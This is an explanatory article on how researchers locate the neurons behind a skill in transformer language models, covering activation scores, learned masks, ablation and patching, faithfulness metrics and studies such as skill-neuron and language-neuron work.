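# Finding the Neurons Behind a Skill in a Language Model: Learned Masks and Activation Scores

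## What a skill neuron is and what it means to locate one

A language model is a neural network that takes in a stretch of text and scores every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). It contains many thousands of small computing units called neurons. A skill neuron is one that researchers have tied to a particular task, such as telling a favourable film review from an unfavourable one, doing arithmetic or writing code. The model's designers don't assign these tasks to neurons. Training adjusts the model's weights until its predictions are good, and researchers have to find out afterwards which neurons matter for which task.

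The term "skill neuron" comes from *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2022), where it means a neuron whose activity predicts the right answer to a task. Such a neuron may or may not cause the model's behaviour.

### From the residual stream to the single neuron

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. A layer does not replace the vector but adds to it, and the running total is the residual stream. Each layer makes two additions. Attention brings in information from other positions in the text, and the feed-forward layer, or MLP, then works on each position separately. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the total after layer i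 as

r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i)

where a is the output of attention and m the output of the feed-forward layer. (The formula omits the normalisation steps, which rescale the vector along the way.) After the last layer the model converts the total into one raw score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary, and the logits into probabilities.

In older models such as RoBERTa, the feed-forward layer multiplies its input x by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. Newer models such as Llama and Gemma have a gated version with three matrices, which Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, give as

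h = act(W_gate x) × (W_up x)

MLP(x) = W_down h

Here act is the nonlinear function and × multiplies entry by entry. Neuron j consists of row j of W_gate, row j of W_up and column j of W_down. Its activation at that token position is h_j. If the gate gives 3 and the W_up row gives −0.5, the activation is −1.5. A gated neuron can therefore have a strongly negative activation, which changes the output just as much as a positive one of the same size.

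Multiplying a matrix by a vector amounts to adding up the matrix's columns, each weighted by one entry of the vector. With d_j for column j of W_down, the output becomes

MLP(x) = h_1 d_1 + h_2 d_2 + … + h_n d_n

so the layer adds one vector per neuron to the residual stream. *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons* (2026) uses the name "output vector" for d_j. It is fixed once training ends, and only h_j varies with the text. Setting h_j to zero removes one term and leaves the rest of that layer's sum as it was, although later layers then receive a different total and may respond to it.

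RoBERTa-base has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons, or 36,864 in all. Gemma-2-9B has 42 layers of 14,336 neurons, or 602,112 in all. Both models have too many neurons to test every possible set.

The activation is the number before W_down, and that position matters. Arora and colleagues searched for the units behind subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, both among the entries of h and among the entries of the layer's output, and needed about a hundred times fewer units when they used h. They attribute this to the nonlinear function, which acts on each entry of h separately and so gives individual entries a meaning that the entries of the output vector lack. Wang and colleagues point out that some papers use "neuron" for one coordinate of a token's vector. The results in those papers concern different objects.

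### Why one neuron may serve several purposes

In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call a neuron polysemantic when two distinct concepts both activate it strongly and intervening on it changes behaviour related to both. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions by storing them as overlapping directions, so that each neuron is involved in several features. Barez and colleagues still class this as a hypothesis, and there are rival explanations. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that polysemantic units also arise in models with capacity to spare, and that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model. Some cases may have a simpler explanation. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) attributes most of the neurons active for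 both the financial and the river sense of "bank" to the shared word form.

A neuron that helps with arithmetic may also help with dates, and switching it off will then hurt both skills. When locating skill neurons, this effect matters more than why one neuron serves both.

### A skill is a set of examples and a measure of success

To locate a skill such as arithmetic in a network, researchers must first define it in a form that a computer can test. In the work that Barez and colleagues survey, a capability is a dataset of queries that exercise it, and a search succeeds if the components it finds recover the model's performance on that dataset. Performance might mean accuracy, the probability of the right answer, or the logit of the right token minus the logit of a wrong one. For example, Arora and colleagues use the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is" after the opening "The parents".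 A logit difference can shrink gradually without changing accuracy until the answer flips, so the two measures can give different estimates of how much a neuron matters.

The choice of examples can strongly affect which neurons are found. Elhelo and colleagues tested the same facts in several formats, including open questions, fill-in-the-blank sentences, multiple choice and true-or-false statements. For each pair of fact and format, they searched for a small set of neurons and attention heads (the parallel units of the attention layers). On facts about countries' official languages in the model OLMo-2-7B, switching off the set for one format cut performance in that format by 29 to 89 percent. It changed performance on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, by at most 8 percent. The search was built to favour such separation, so the result shows that separable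 sets exist but does not rule out shared ones. Still, a researcher who located "knowledge of official languages" using only multiple-choice questions might well have found something narrower than that phrase suggests.

### Scores, gradients and masks

In a scoring method, the researcher runs the model on the examples, records what each neuron does and reduces the record to one score per neuron. The researcher then ranks the neurons by score and chooses how many to keep from the top. The score may measure how well the neuron's activation alone predicts the correct label, as in Wang and colleagues' work, or how much the neuron adds to the output. Because a score usually treats each neuron by itself, two neurons that do the same job can both score high, while neurons that are useful only in combination can score low.

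Gradient attribution also produces a ranked list, but its number is an estimate of what an intervention would do. It multiplies a neuron's activation by the derivative of the performance measure M with respect to that activation:

estimated loss from setting neuron j to zero ≈ h_j × ∂M/∂h_j

If the activation is 2 and M rises by 0.3 per unit of activation, zeroing the neuron should lower M by 0.6. One backward pass gives the derivatives for all neurons. The estimate assumes that M changes linearly as the activation goes from its present value to zero, which may not hold because the network contains many nonlinear functions.

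Learned masks also use gradients, but to train a set of switches rather than to rank neurons. Each neuron gets a switch that multiplies its activation and ends up at 0 or 1. Gradient descent adjusts only the switches, not the model's weights, to lower a loss that combines performance on the examples with the number of neurons selected. A keep-mask retains the smallest set of neurons with which the model still performs the skill. A remove-mask selects neurons whose removal breaks the skill but spares other abilities. Because training adjusts all the switches together, a mask can pick up combinations of neurons that individual scores miss. Barez and colleagues report that this kind of optimisation usually yields sparser results than attribution or one-at-a-time intervention, but it involves randomness and is sensitive to settings such as the learning rate.

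Some papers select units other than neurons. Bayazit and colleagues trained masks over single weights, and Elhelo and colleagues adapted that method to mask both attention heads and neurons. *Weight Patching* (2026) also treats heads and neurons as parallel units, because both add a vector to the residual stream. A neuron comprises a whole row or column of each matrix, so locating a skill in one percent of the weights is a different finding from locating it in one percent of the neurons.

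### Switching neurons off

Whichever method produced it, a list of neurons is a proposal, and researchers test it by intervening on the model. For a set of neurons S and an input x, Barez and colleagues define the effect as

effect of S = M(model on x) − M(model on x with S given replacement values)

Common interventions differ in how they change the neurons' activations. Zero ablation sets the activations to zero, which has the same result as deleting the neurons' weights. It is simple, but it can put the network into a state that no real text produces. Mean ablation replaces each activation with the neuron's average over a collection of texts, which removes what the neuron conveys about the particular input but keeps its constant part. A third method adds noise to the activations. Wang and colleagues used noise from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. The damage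 depends on the neuron's usual range, since noise of that size barely changes an activation near 2.5.

Activation patching replaces a neuron's value with the value the same neuron took on a different input. Researchers can patch a value from a corrupted or unrelated input into a run that gives the correct answer, to see whether the answer becomes wrong. They can also patch a value from a correct run into a corrupted one, to see whether the correct answer returns. When the new value comes from another ordinary prompt and serves only to displace the original, the method is usually called resampling.

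These choices can reverse a conclusion. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gave Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, ten two-option questions about capital cities and chose 12 neurons by the effect of zeroing them. Zeroing all 12 lowered the margin between the right and wrong options by 27 percent, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But resampling the chosen neurons, which replaced their activations with those from other capital questions, also had almost no effect. Their activations hardly varied, with a median deviation of 0.12 against a median magnitude of 2.53. The answer depended on the near-constant signal these neurons supplied, and Yavuz found no sign that they carried information specific to Paris. The models and samples are small, but one clear case is enough to show that zero ablation and resampling test different things.

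### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

A set of neurons is necessary for a skill if ablating the set makes the skill fail. It is sufficient if it can produce or restore the skill when the other neurons are ablated or have corrupted input. It is specific if intervening on it leaves other abilities nearly unchanged. A set can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, ablating an entire layer might destroy arithmetic, which would make the layer necessary, but it would probably destroy many other abilities too, so the layer would not be specific.

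There are two ways to test sufficiency, and they are not equally demanding. One can ablate everything outside the set and see whether the skill survives. Or one can spoil the prompt, as Elhelo and colleagues did by replacing the name "France" with placeholder letters, and patch in the set's activations from a run on the intact prompt. They report the share of the lost accuracy that returns:

reconstruction rate = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

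If accuracy is 90 percent on clean prompts, 10 percent on corrupted ones and 70 percent after patching, then patching recovers 60 of the 80 percentage points lost, a rate of 75 percent. Elhelo and colleagues found rates from 69 to 102 percent on the official-language facts. Because the rest of the network keeps working in this version, the test shows that the set can supply the missing information, but not that it could do the task alone. Elhelo and colleagues make the same reservation about their results.

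Faithfulness and completeness turn the stricter tests into numbers. Both come from research on circuits, meaning sets of components, with the connections between them, that together carry out a behaviour. Let m(all) be the average performance of the intact model, m(none) its performance with every candidate unit ablated, m(S) its performance with everything outside S ablated, and m(rest) its performance with only S ablated. In Arora and colleagues' version, which uses mean ablation,

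faithfulness = (m(S) − m(none)) / (m(all) − m(none))

completeness = (m(rest) − m(none)) / (m(all) − m(none))

Suppose the logit difference is 5 in the intact model and 1 with everything ablated. If the chosen set on its own gives 4.2, faithfulness is 3.2/4 = 0.8. If the model without the set gives 1.4, completeness is 0.4/4 = 0.1. Ideally, faithfulness is 1 and completeness is 0. The name "completeness" is confusing because a low score is better, meaning that little of the skill is left outside the set. If the model without the set still reached 3.8, completeness would be 0.7, and the set would be nearly sufficient but not very necessary. On subject–verb agreement, Arora and colleagues came close to the ideal on both measures with about 200 neurons.

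"Completeness" also has an older, stricter meaning. As *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) states it, the circuit and the full model should behave alike when any subset K of the circuit is removed from both. A circuit of 12 neurons has 4,096 subsets, and Yavuz measured the effect of every subset of a group that size. A circuit of 200 neurons has more than 10^60. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) therefore suggests using the weaker criteria of necessity and sufficiency.

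All of these figures depend on how the ablation was done. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) re-examined a well-known circuit in GPT-2 and found that its faithfulness score was sensitive to the ablation method. A score is therefore hard to interpret if the type of ablation isn't reported with it.

### Prediction, cause and uniqueness

A study may claim that a neuron's activation predicts the skill, that the neuron causes the skill, or that the neuron belongs to the only set that could produce the skill. Each claim needs its own evidence, but papers easily shift from one to another.

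Observing a neuron's activations is enough to show that they predict a label. Wang and colleagues show a neuron in RoBERTa-base whose activation tends to be much higher for positive sentences than for negative ones. The neuron may still do nothing for the task, since many neurons can respond to sentiment in the residual stream, and later layers may not use what some of them add. Neurons can also affect the task while predicting little. The near-constant neurons in Yavuz's capital questions could hardly predict which answer was right, yet zeroing them lowered the margin.

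Showing that neurons contribute causally to a skill requires an intervention and a comparison. Wang and colleagues added noise to the top-ranked neurons and saw accuracy fall much further than when they added it to random neurons. Yavuz's result shows that comparing with random neurons is not enough. Disrupting a group of neurons can lower accuracy more than disrupting random ones even if the group is part of the model's general machinery, so specificity needs a separate test.

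Uniqueness is much harder to establish, and there are good reasons to doubt it in most cases. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. An input X, either 0 or 1, is copied to two nodes A and B, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. Either node alone reproduces the behaviour, so removing one changes nothing and neither is necessary. Looking for the smallest sufficient set does not settle which node matters, because A alone and B alone are equally small.

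Trained networks show the same pattern. Yavuz asked three models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters questions such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. Patching 12 neurons with activations from a simpler question, who the main character is, usually changed the answer from Scar to Simba, or made the corresponding change in other questions. Of the questions where patching all 12 changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it in 3 of 10 for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can all be faithful to one task.

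Redundancy can also hide a component's causal role. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes backup attention heads that increase their contribution when researchers ablate the important ones, so a small drop in performance after ablation does not prove that the ablated component did not contribute. Researchers can steer a skill using one sufficient set of components among several, but they cannot rely on one set to delete the skill, because the model may still be able to perform it with another.

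## Scoring neurons by how well they predict the skill

The most direct way to score a neuron is to treat its activation as a guess at the right answer and count how often the guess is correct. Wang and colleagues used this idea in their 2022 method. It needs examples with known labels, such as film reviews marked positive or negative, and one number from each neuron for each review. But a neuron has a separate activation at every token, so a 200-token review yields 200 numbers per neuron. Wang and colleagues therefore added extra positions to the text and measured the neurons' activations only there.

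### Training a soft prompt

The extra positions hold a soft prompt, a series of vectors placed before the text's token vectors. These vectors have the same length as token vectors but need not correspond to any word. Wang and colleagues used 127 of them, starting from random values. They kept RoBERTa-base's weights fixed and trained the vectors by gradient descent until the model filled a blank in the input with "Positive" for favourable reviews and "Negative" for unfavourable ones. Attention in RoBERTa runs in both directions, so the prompt positions can receive information from the whole review even though they come before it.

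### Turning activations into a score

With the trained prompt in place, Wang and colleagues score each neuron in five steps.

1. At one prompt position, average the neuron's activation over the training examples. This average is the threshold.
2. On a separate validation set, predict label 1 whenever the activation at that position is above the threshold, and label 0 otherwise. Acc is the share of predictions that match the true labels.
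3. Take the larger of Acc and 1 − Acc.
4. Repeat this for every prompt position and keep the best result.
5. Repeat everything with five separately trained prompts and average the five best results.

In one line, for neuron j,

score(j) = average over prompts of [ max over positions p of max(Acc(j, p), 1 − Acc(j, p)) ]

In an example with ten validation sentences and two neurons at a single prompt position, neuron A has a threshold of 0.4 and neuron B has a threshold of 1.2.

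| Sentence | Label | Activation of A | Activation of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | positive | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 2 | positive | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 3 | positive | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 4 | positive | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| 5 | positive | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| 6 | negative | 0.2 | 1.9 |
| 7 | negative | 0.0 | 2.1 |
| 8 | negative | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| 9 | negative | 0.1 | 1.8 |
| 10 | negative | 0.3 | 2.0 |

Neuron A is above its threshold on four of the five positive sentences and below it on four of the five negative ones. If "above" predicts positive, eight of the ten predictions are correct and A scores 0.8. Neuron B is above its threshold on all five negative sentences and one positive sentence. The same rule gets only one sentence right, so Acc is 0.1 and 1 − Acc is 0.9. B ranks higher than A because reversing its predictions gets nine sentences right. If 0.9 is B's best result on the first prompt and its best results on the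 other four are 0.8, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.9, its final score is the average, 0.84.

Wang and colleagues chose steps 3 and 4 after preliminary experiments, in which scores were much lower when they averaged over prompt positions or counted only neurons with high activations for label 1. But keeping the best of 127 positions raises even an uninformative neuron's score somewhat above 0.5.

A task with three labels needs two rounds of scoring. For MNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, Wang and colleagues first scored neurons on how well they distinguished "follows" from "contradicts", and then "neither" from the other two. A list of 100 skill neurons includes 50 from each round.

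### What the scores showed in RoBERTa

In 2022 Wang and colleagues applied the method to seven English classification tasks and compared the percentage accuracy of the best neurons with that of the whole prompt-tuned model.

| Task | Decision | Whole model | Best neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | sentiment of sentences from film reviews | 91.8 | 91.6 |
| IMDB | sentiment of full film reviews | 91.6 | 92.0 |
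| TweetEval | sentiment of tweets, three labels | 70.0 | 56.0 |
| MNLI | relation between two sentences, three labels | 76.8 | 74.7 |
| QNLI | whether a sentence answers a question | 85.7 | 86.0 |
| AG News | business or sport | 98.8 | 98.9 |
| DBpedia | company or athlete | 99.7 | 99.8 |

For the two-label tasks, the last column gives the score of the best neuron. For TweetEval and MNLI, it gives the accuracy of a small classifier that uses only the best neuron from each round. On five tasks, one neuron out of 36,864 predicts the label about as well as the model does. On TweetEval, two neurons fall 14 points short of the model, so much of what the model uses to sort tweets must lie outside those two neurons.

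A near-perfect match is less surprising than it seems, because a neuron in the upper layers can score well just by reflecting an answer that earlier layers have computed. In a later replication, the most predictive neurons tended to be in those layers.

Most of the predictive information in these neurons comes from the model's original training, although the trained prompt makes that information easier to read. Wang and colleagues repeated the search with random, untrained prompt vectors and still found a neuron with 78.1 percent accuracy on SST-2. A prompt written in ordinary words gave 83.3 percent, while a model with random weights gave 52.8 percent. The neurons also do more than select the words "Positive" and "Negative". When they trained the prompts with random words as labels, the neuron rankings still agreed closely, with an average rank correlation of 0.87.

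The noise test gives the ranking some causal support, and its effect carries over between similar tasks. Even adding noise to the neurons ranked highest for SST-2 and IMDB, the other two sentiment tasks, lowered accuracy on TweetEval far more than adding noise to random neurons. Adding it to the top neurons for the topic and inference tasks had less effect. Tasks of the same type also have more similar rankings than tasks of different types, especially in the higher layers. These results are evidence that the neurons are specific to a type of task, but they cover only seven classification tasks, so they don't show whether the sentiment neurons are also used for something like translation.

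The choice of score matters. When Wang and colleagues ranked the same neurons by an older "selectivity index", adding noise to the top-ranked neurons did no more damage than adding it to random ones.

In a further test, they left only the top 2 percent of neurons active in each of the upper nine of RoBERTa's twelve layers and fixed the others there at their average activations. After prompt tuning, the reduced model reached 89.3 percent on SST-2, down from 91.8, and 70.0 percent on MNLI, down from 76.8. This comes close to testing whether those neurons are sufficient for the tasks, but the three lowest layers were left intact, and the new prompt could adapt to the remaining neurons.

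### Neurons that predict an answer the model does not give

In *On the Relationship between Skill Neurons and Robustness in Prompt Tuning*, Ackermann and Ohmer (2023) repeated the search in RoBERTa-base and T5-base, which has an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output. They found highly predictive neurons in RoBERTa and in T5's encoder. To test these neurons, they zeroed activations instead of adding noise, because T5's activations are much larger and the same noise would have disturbed T5 less. Zeroing the top 1 to 15 percent of neurons lowered accuracy much more than zeroing random neurons.

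They then tested on adversarial data, which consists of examples altered with typos, synonyms or distracting text to make models fail without changing the correct answer. RoBERTa's accuracy fell to between 37 and 45 percent on three two-label tasks, which is worse than guessing. T5 reached 59 percent on detecting paraphrased questions, 60 percent on QNLI and 45 percent on SST-2. The paraphrase result is weak evidence of robustness, because always giving the most common label would also score 59 percent.

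The two models also differed in their neurons. In T5, neurons ranked similarly on altered and ordinary examples, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.84, while in RoBERTa the correlations were close to zero. Some of T5's agreement comes from neurons that are inactive on every task and always rank low, but a clear difference remained after Ackermann and Ohmer corrected for T5's generally higher correlations. Zeroing the skill neurons found on ordinary data also hurt T5 on the altered paraphrase and QNLI examples more than zeroing random neurons did, but had no such effect in RoBERTa. Ackermann and Ohmer suggest that a model may resist attack when it keeps using the same skill neurons. This is still a hypothesis, since they tested only two models and three datasets. The altered examples were also designed to fool RoBERTa and its relative BERT, which could instead explain the difference between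 the models.

On the altered data, almost every neuron's score was higher than the model's accuracy. Keeping the best of 100 prompt positions probably explains part of the gap. Ackermann and Ohmer also conclude that some neurons may predict the right label without the model relying on them. If so, a neuron can indicate the correct answer even when the model gives the wrong one.

### Replacing the label with any number

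Many skills have no two-valued label. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Auxiliary Metrics Help Decoding Skill Neurons in the Wild*, therefore replaced the label with any number m that one can attach to an example, such as the model's loss on it. In place of accuracy they used the Pearson correlation between that number and the neuron's activation a at a prompt position:

r = Σ (a_i − ā)(m_i − m̄) / √[ Σ (a_i − ā)² × Σ (m_i − m̄)² ]

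Here i runs over the examples, and ā and m̄ are averages. The result lies between −1 and 1. If m is 1 for positive sentences and 0 for negative ones, neuron A from the table has a correlation of 0.54 and neuron B has −0.86, so B again ranks first by absolute value. Unlike accuracy, correlation depends on how far each activation is from the average, not only on which side of the average it falls.

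Zhao and colleagues used Qwen1.5-1.8B, an open model with 1.8 billion parameters, and 20 soft tokens. Each position in this model receives information only from earlier ones, so they placed the soft prompt after the instruction. They scored each neuron by its largest correlation over the 20 positions and kept the neurons whose scores had the largest absolute values. As published, the formula would give a neuron with correlations of −0.8 and 0.1 at two positions a score of 0.1. A reimplementation can avoid this by taking absolute values before choosing the position.

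The first experiment used Skill-Mix, a framework for generating text that exercises named skills. GPT-4 wrote question-and-answer pairs that called for either spatial reasoning or a metaphor, with m indicating which. The top neuron's activations differed clearly between the two groups. But a neuron that responds to words for objects and positions would also show this difference, even if it doesn't help the model reason about space.

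The second experiment held the task constant. It used HANS, a set of sentence pairs for testing whether a model relies on superficial cues, such as shared words, to judge that one sentence follows from another. Zhao and colleagues set m to 1 when an example involved the shared-words cue. The top neuron's activations separated these examples from those built on the other two cues, and also separated those two groups from each other. The correlations were modest. The cut-off for the top ten neurons was 0.43, which accounts for less than a fifth of the variation (0.43² ≈ 0.18).

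In the third experiment, Zhao and colleagues supplied no label for any subskill. The task was multiple-choice arithmetic, and m was the model's loss on each question. They took a top-ranked neuron and read the ten questions on which its activation was lowest. All ten were multiplications that can be answered from the last digit alone. For example, 56510 × 52373 must end in 0 because 0 × 3 = 0, and the correct option, 2959598230, ends in 0 while options such as 16619555 do not. When they divided the questions by whether this shortcut works, the neuron's activations differed clearly between the two groups. The score had led them to a hypothesis about last digits without a label for that subskill.

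This is still a hypothesis about how the model gets its answers. The neuron might cause the model to take the shortcut, or it might respond to some other feature that makes these questions easy. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only correlation, and they leave interventions on the neurons to future work.

### Average precision

Other scores need no soft prompt. Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2020), in *Finding Experts in Transformer Models*, represented a concept by two sets of sentences, one that contains it and one that does not. They took each neuron's highest activation in each sentence and measured how well that number ranks the sentences. Their measure is average precision, the area under the precision–recall curve, which one can calculate as

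AP = average, over all sentences with the concept, of (sentences with the concept ranked at or above this one) / (all sentences ranked at or above this one)

Ranking the sentences in the table by neuron A's activation puts four positive sentences first and the fifth last. The neuron's average precision is therefore (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 5/10) / 5 = 0.90. Average precision doesn't require choosing a threshold. An uninformative neuron scores roughly the share of sentences that contain the concept, which is 0.5 here but would be 0.01 for a concept found in one sentence in a hundred.

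Average precision is high only when a neuron's highest activations are on examples of the concept. Neuron B is the better predictor by accuracy, but it has an average precision of only 0.36 for "positive" because its highest activations are on negative sentences. Its average precision for "negative" is 0.97. A researcher who keeps only the neurons with the highest average precision for "positive" will miss neurons like B.

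Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024), in *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, therefore kept both ends of the ranking when they looked for neurons tied to a language. For each of six languages, they took the 1,000 units with the highest average precision and the 1,000 with the lowest. They then fixed these units at their typical values for the target language and let the model generate text freely. In the 1.7-billion-parameter version of BLOOM, a multilingual model, the target language appeared in 12 percent of outputs before the change, 55 percent with the top units fixed, 60 percent with the bottom units fixed and 93 percent with both. The searches also covered attention-layer outputs, so not all the units are neurons in the sense used here.

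How well steering works depends on the setting. In *Can Language Neuron Intervention Reduce Non-Target Language Output?*, Xie, Kim and colleagues (2025) used the same score on models trained to follow instructions, with prompts that named the desired language. Averaged over models, tasks and languages, the intervention reduced output in the wrong language by only 0.83 percent. It usually made words of the target language more probable, but often not by enough to make them the model's most probable output.

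### Activation-probability entropy

Average precision compares one class with everything else. Language activation probability entropy, or LAPE, handles several classes at once. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, introduced it for seven natural languages. For each neuron they measured p_k, the share of tokens in language k at which the neuron is "on", converted these shares into proportions that add up to 1, and calculated the entropy:

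q_k = p_k / (p_1 + p_2 + … + p_n)

LAPE = −Σ q_k log q_k

Low entropy means a neuron's activity is concentrated in one or two languages. For example, a neuron that is active on 64 percent of French tokens, 8 percent of English tokens and 8 percent of Chinese tokens has proportions of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Its LAPE, using natural logarithms, is 0.64. A neuron equally active in all three languages would have a LAPE of log 3, or about 1.10.

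A neuron that is on for 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 percent of tokens in three languages also gets an entropy of 0.64, although it is nearly always off. *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that almost inactive neurons can trivially have low entropy, so the method needs a minimum activity level. Tang and colleagues kept the 1 percent of neurons with the lowest entropy and required p_k to exceed the 95th percentile of all activation probabilities. In LLaMA-2 70B that threshold was 0.515, so a neuron had to be on for more than half of all tokens in at least one language.

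Zeroing the neurons for one language raised the model's prediction error mainly in that language. When Tang and colleagues scored neurons by mean activation instead of the probability of being on, zeroing one language's neurons affected other languages more. For example, zeroing the Indonesian neurons also harmed performance in Spanish. They found only 836 English neurons in LLaMA-2 70B, compared with about 5,000 to 6,000 for each other language, and guessed that a model trained mostly on English needs few English-specific neurons.

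The definition of "on" may be part of the reason. Tang and colleagues count a neuron as on when its gate, act(W_gate x), is above zero. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) instead compares the whole distribution of gate values in each language, including the negative ones. Between 63 and 72 percent of the English neurons found this way had a negative average on English text, so a count of positive values cannot pick them out. The paper tested both methods in Llama-3.1-8B by disabling neurons, which meant replacing each neuron's gate value with its average over the other languages. Disabling the English neurons chosen by LAPE did no measurable damage to English, while disabling those chosen by the new method raised the average loss per token by 1.47. Moving random neurons equally far from their usual values had about 1 percent of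 the effect, so the size of the change alone does not explain the damage.

LAPE also works poorly on the full activation h_j, the product of the gate and the W_up term, so in a gated model it is better to calculate it at the gate. The gate is positive at about a quarter of tokens, and this share varies between languages. The product is positive about half the time in every language, so its entropy differs little from neuron to neuron. The same 2026 comparison measures selectivity as the damage to the target language divided by the damage to the others. Using the product instead of the gate reduced LAPE's selectivity from 22.8 to 4.5 and the new method's from 273.7 to 193.9.

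### What is lost in combining tokens

Without a soft prompt, a researcher has to combine a neuron's activations over the tokens of a text into one number. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2 at the word "dreadful" and 0 at every other word. Its mean is 0.4 in a five-word sentence and 0.02 in a hundred-word review, although the verdict is the same. The maximum is 2 in both cases, but a stray peak is more likely in a long text, and a strongly negative activation doesn't affect the maximum. Both measures also discard the activation's position in the text.

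These losses matter less when the method of combining suits the skill. Suau and colleagues took the maximum so that sentence length would not affect the result, and the maximum suits concepts that a single word can reveal. Kojima and colleagues used the mean instead because they wanted neurons that respond throughout a text in a given language. LAPE selects for such neurons more strictly, since its activity threshold removes any neuron that responds to only a few words. For labels that apply to a whole text, one can change what LAPE counts. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) adapts it to sound recordings by measuring the share of recordings, instead of tokens, on which a neuron is positive.

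The soft prompt has an advantage for sentiment and inference, where the answer depends on how words combine. Attention can gather information from the whole text at a prompt position, so a neuron's single activation there reflects the combination. When Wang and colleagues instead scored neurons on IMDB by their mean or maximum activation over the input tokens, they found hardly any that were highly predictive. They did not establish why prompts work better, and they suspect that other methods could also work.

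### Choosing a score

Accuracy, as Wang and colleagues use it, works well when a task's two labels are about equally common, but it fails when one is rare. If 10 texts in 1,000 contain the concept, a neuron that exceeds its threshold only on a few unrelated texts will be right about 99 percent of the time. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) deliberately introduced errors into a concept's labels to test 18 measures of how well a neuron matches the concept. When they randomly removed half of the positive labels, accuracy fell noticeably for only 24 percent of neurons, while correlation fell for 99 percent.

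They also examined neurons whose function they already knew and scored each measure on how well it separated correct from incorrect concepts, with 1 being perfect. Correlation scored 0.88 and accuracy 0.72. Average precision, with the neuron's activation as the ranking score, passed the label tests on real neurons but scored only 0.69 here. Correlation is therefore a good default, and it is the only one of these scores that works directly with a graded quantity such as loss. Average precision is still useful for ranking neurons on one rare concept, as long as the researcher inspects both ends of the list. LAPE is the natural choice when there are several classes that each mark nearly every token.

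The label needs as much thought as the score. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* applies here.

That 2025 paper uses LAPE to find neurons tied to particular programming languages in CodeLlama 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. These neurons respond to the language of the code, and the score doesn't take into account whether the code is correct. To look for neurons tied to writing correct code, a researcher could give the model programming problems, record whether each solution passes its tests, and correlate each neuron's activations with the results. Easy problems pass more often, so a neuron that responds only to short or familiar problems would also score well. Comparing passes and failures among problems of similar difficulty would remove much of that effect.

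## Scoring neurons by what they contribute, and filtering out the general ones

Accuracy, correlation and LAPE all compare examples that differ in some label or class. A researcher who has only mathematics problems can instead score neurons by how active they are on those problems or how much they add to the layer's output. But a neuron that is very active on mathematics problems may be just as active on recipes and news reports, so these methods also need a reference set of text or tasks outside the skill to identify the general neurons.

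### Neurons that every task depends on

Ji, Chen and colleagues (*Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, 2026) searched for general units on purpose and called them keystone neurons. They count any row or column of the attention and feed-forward matrices as a neuron, a broader definition than the one used here. They gave each model four prompts: a general-knowledge question, a mathematics problem, a programming task and a word problem in Chinese. For each prompt, they averaged each unit's absolute activation over the generated tokens and selected the most active fraction in each block. They kept only the units selected for all four prompts, then zeroed more and more of them, starting from the top, until the model failed.

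In Llama 3.1-8B, zeroing just 30 of 1,245,184 units cut accuracy to 0 on all four test sets. One of these was MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing would score about 25 percent, so the model had stopped giving usable answers. Its perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, rose from 9.6 to 2,011 on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Zeroing 30 random units lowered MMLU accuracy only from 63 to 60 percent.

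The instruction-tuned version of the model has 90 keystone units. Ji and colleagues had to zero about 144,000 random units in this version before all four scores reached 0. Fixing the 90 units at their average activations also destroyed every ability, so the model needs their activations to vary.

These units are among the most active on mathematics problems. Ranking neurons by activity alone would therefore put them near the top of a list of "mathematics neurons", and the list would easily pass a comparison with random neurons. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports an even more extreme case, in which masking three units made a 72-billion-parameter model collapse. That model has 1.1 billion units of this kind, so each is much smaller than a neuron.

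Lower down the ranking, tasks differ more. *SelectInfer* (2026) takes the 40 percent of neurons that are most active on each task. These sets overlap by 59 to 70 percent between different samples of the same task, but by only 24 to 26 percent between different tasks. If the paper measures overlap as the share of the two sets' combined members that appear in both, two random sets of this size would overlap by 25 percent, so the overlap between tasks is about what chance would produce.

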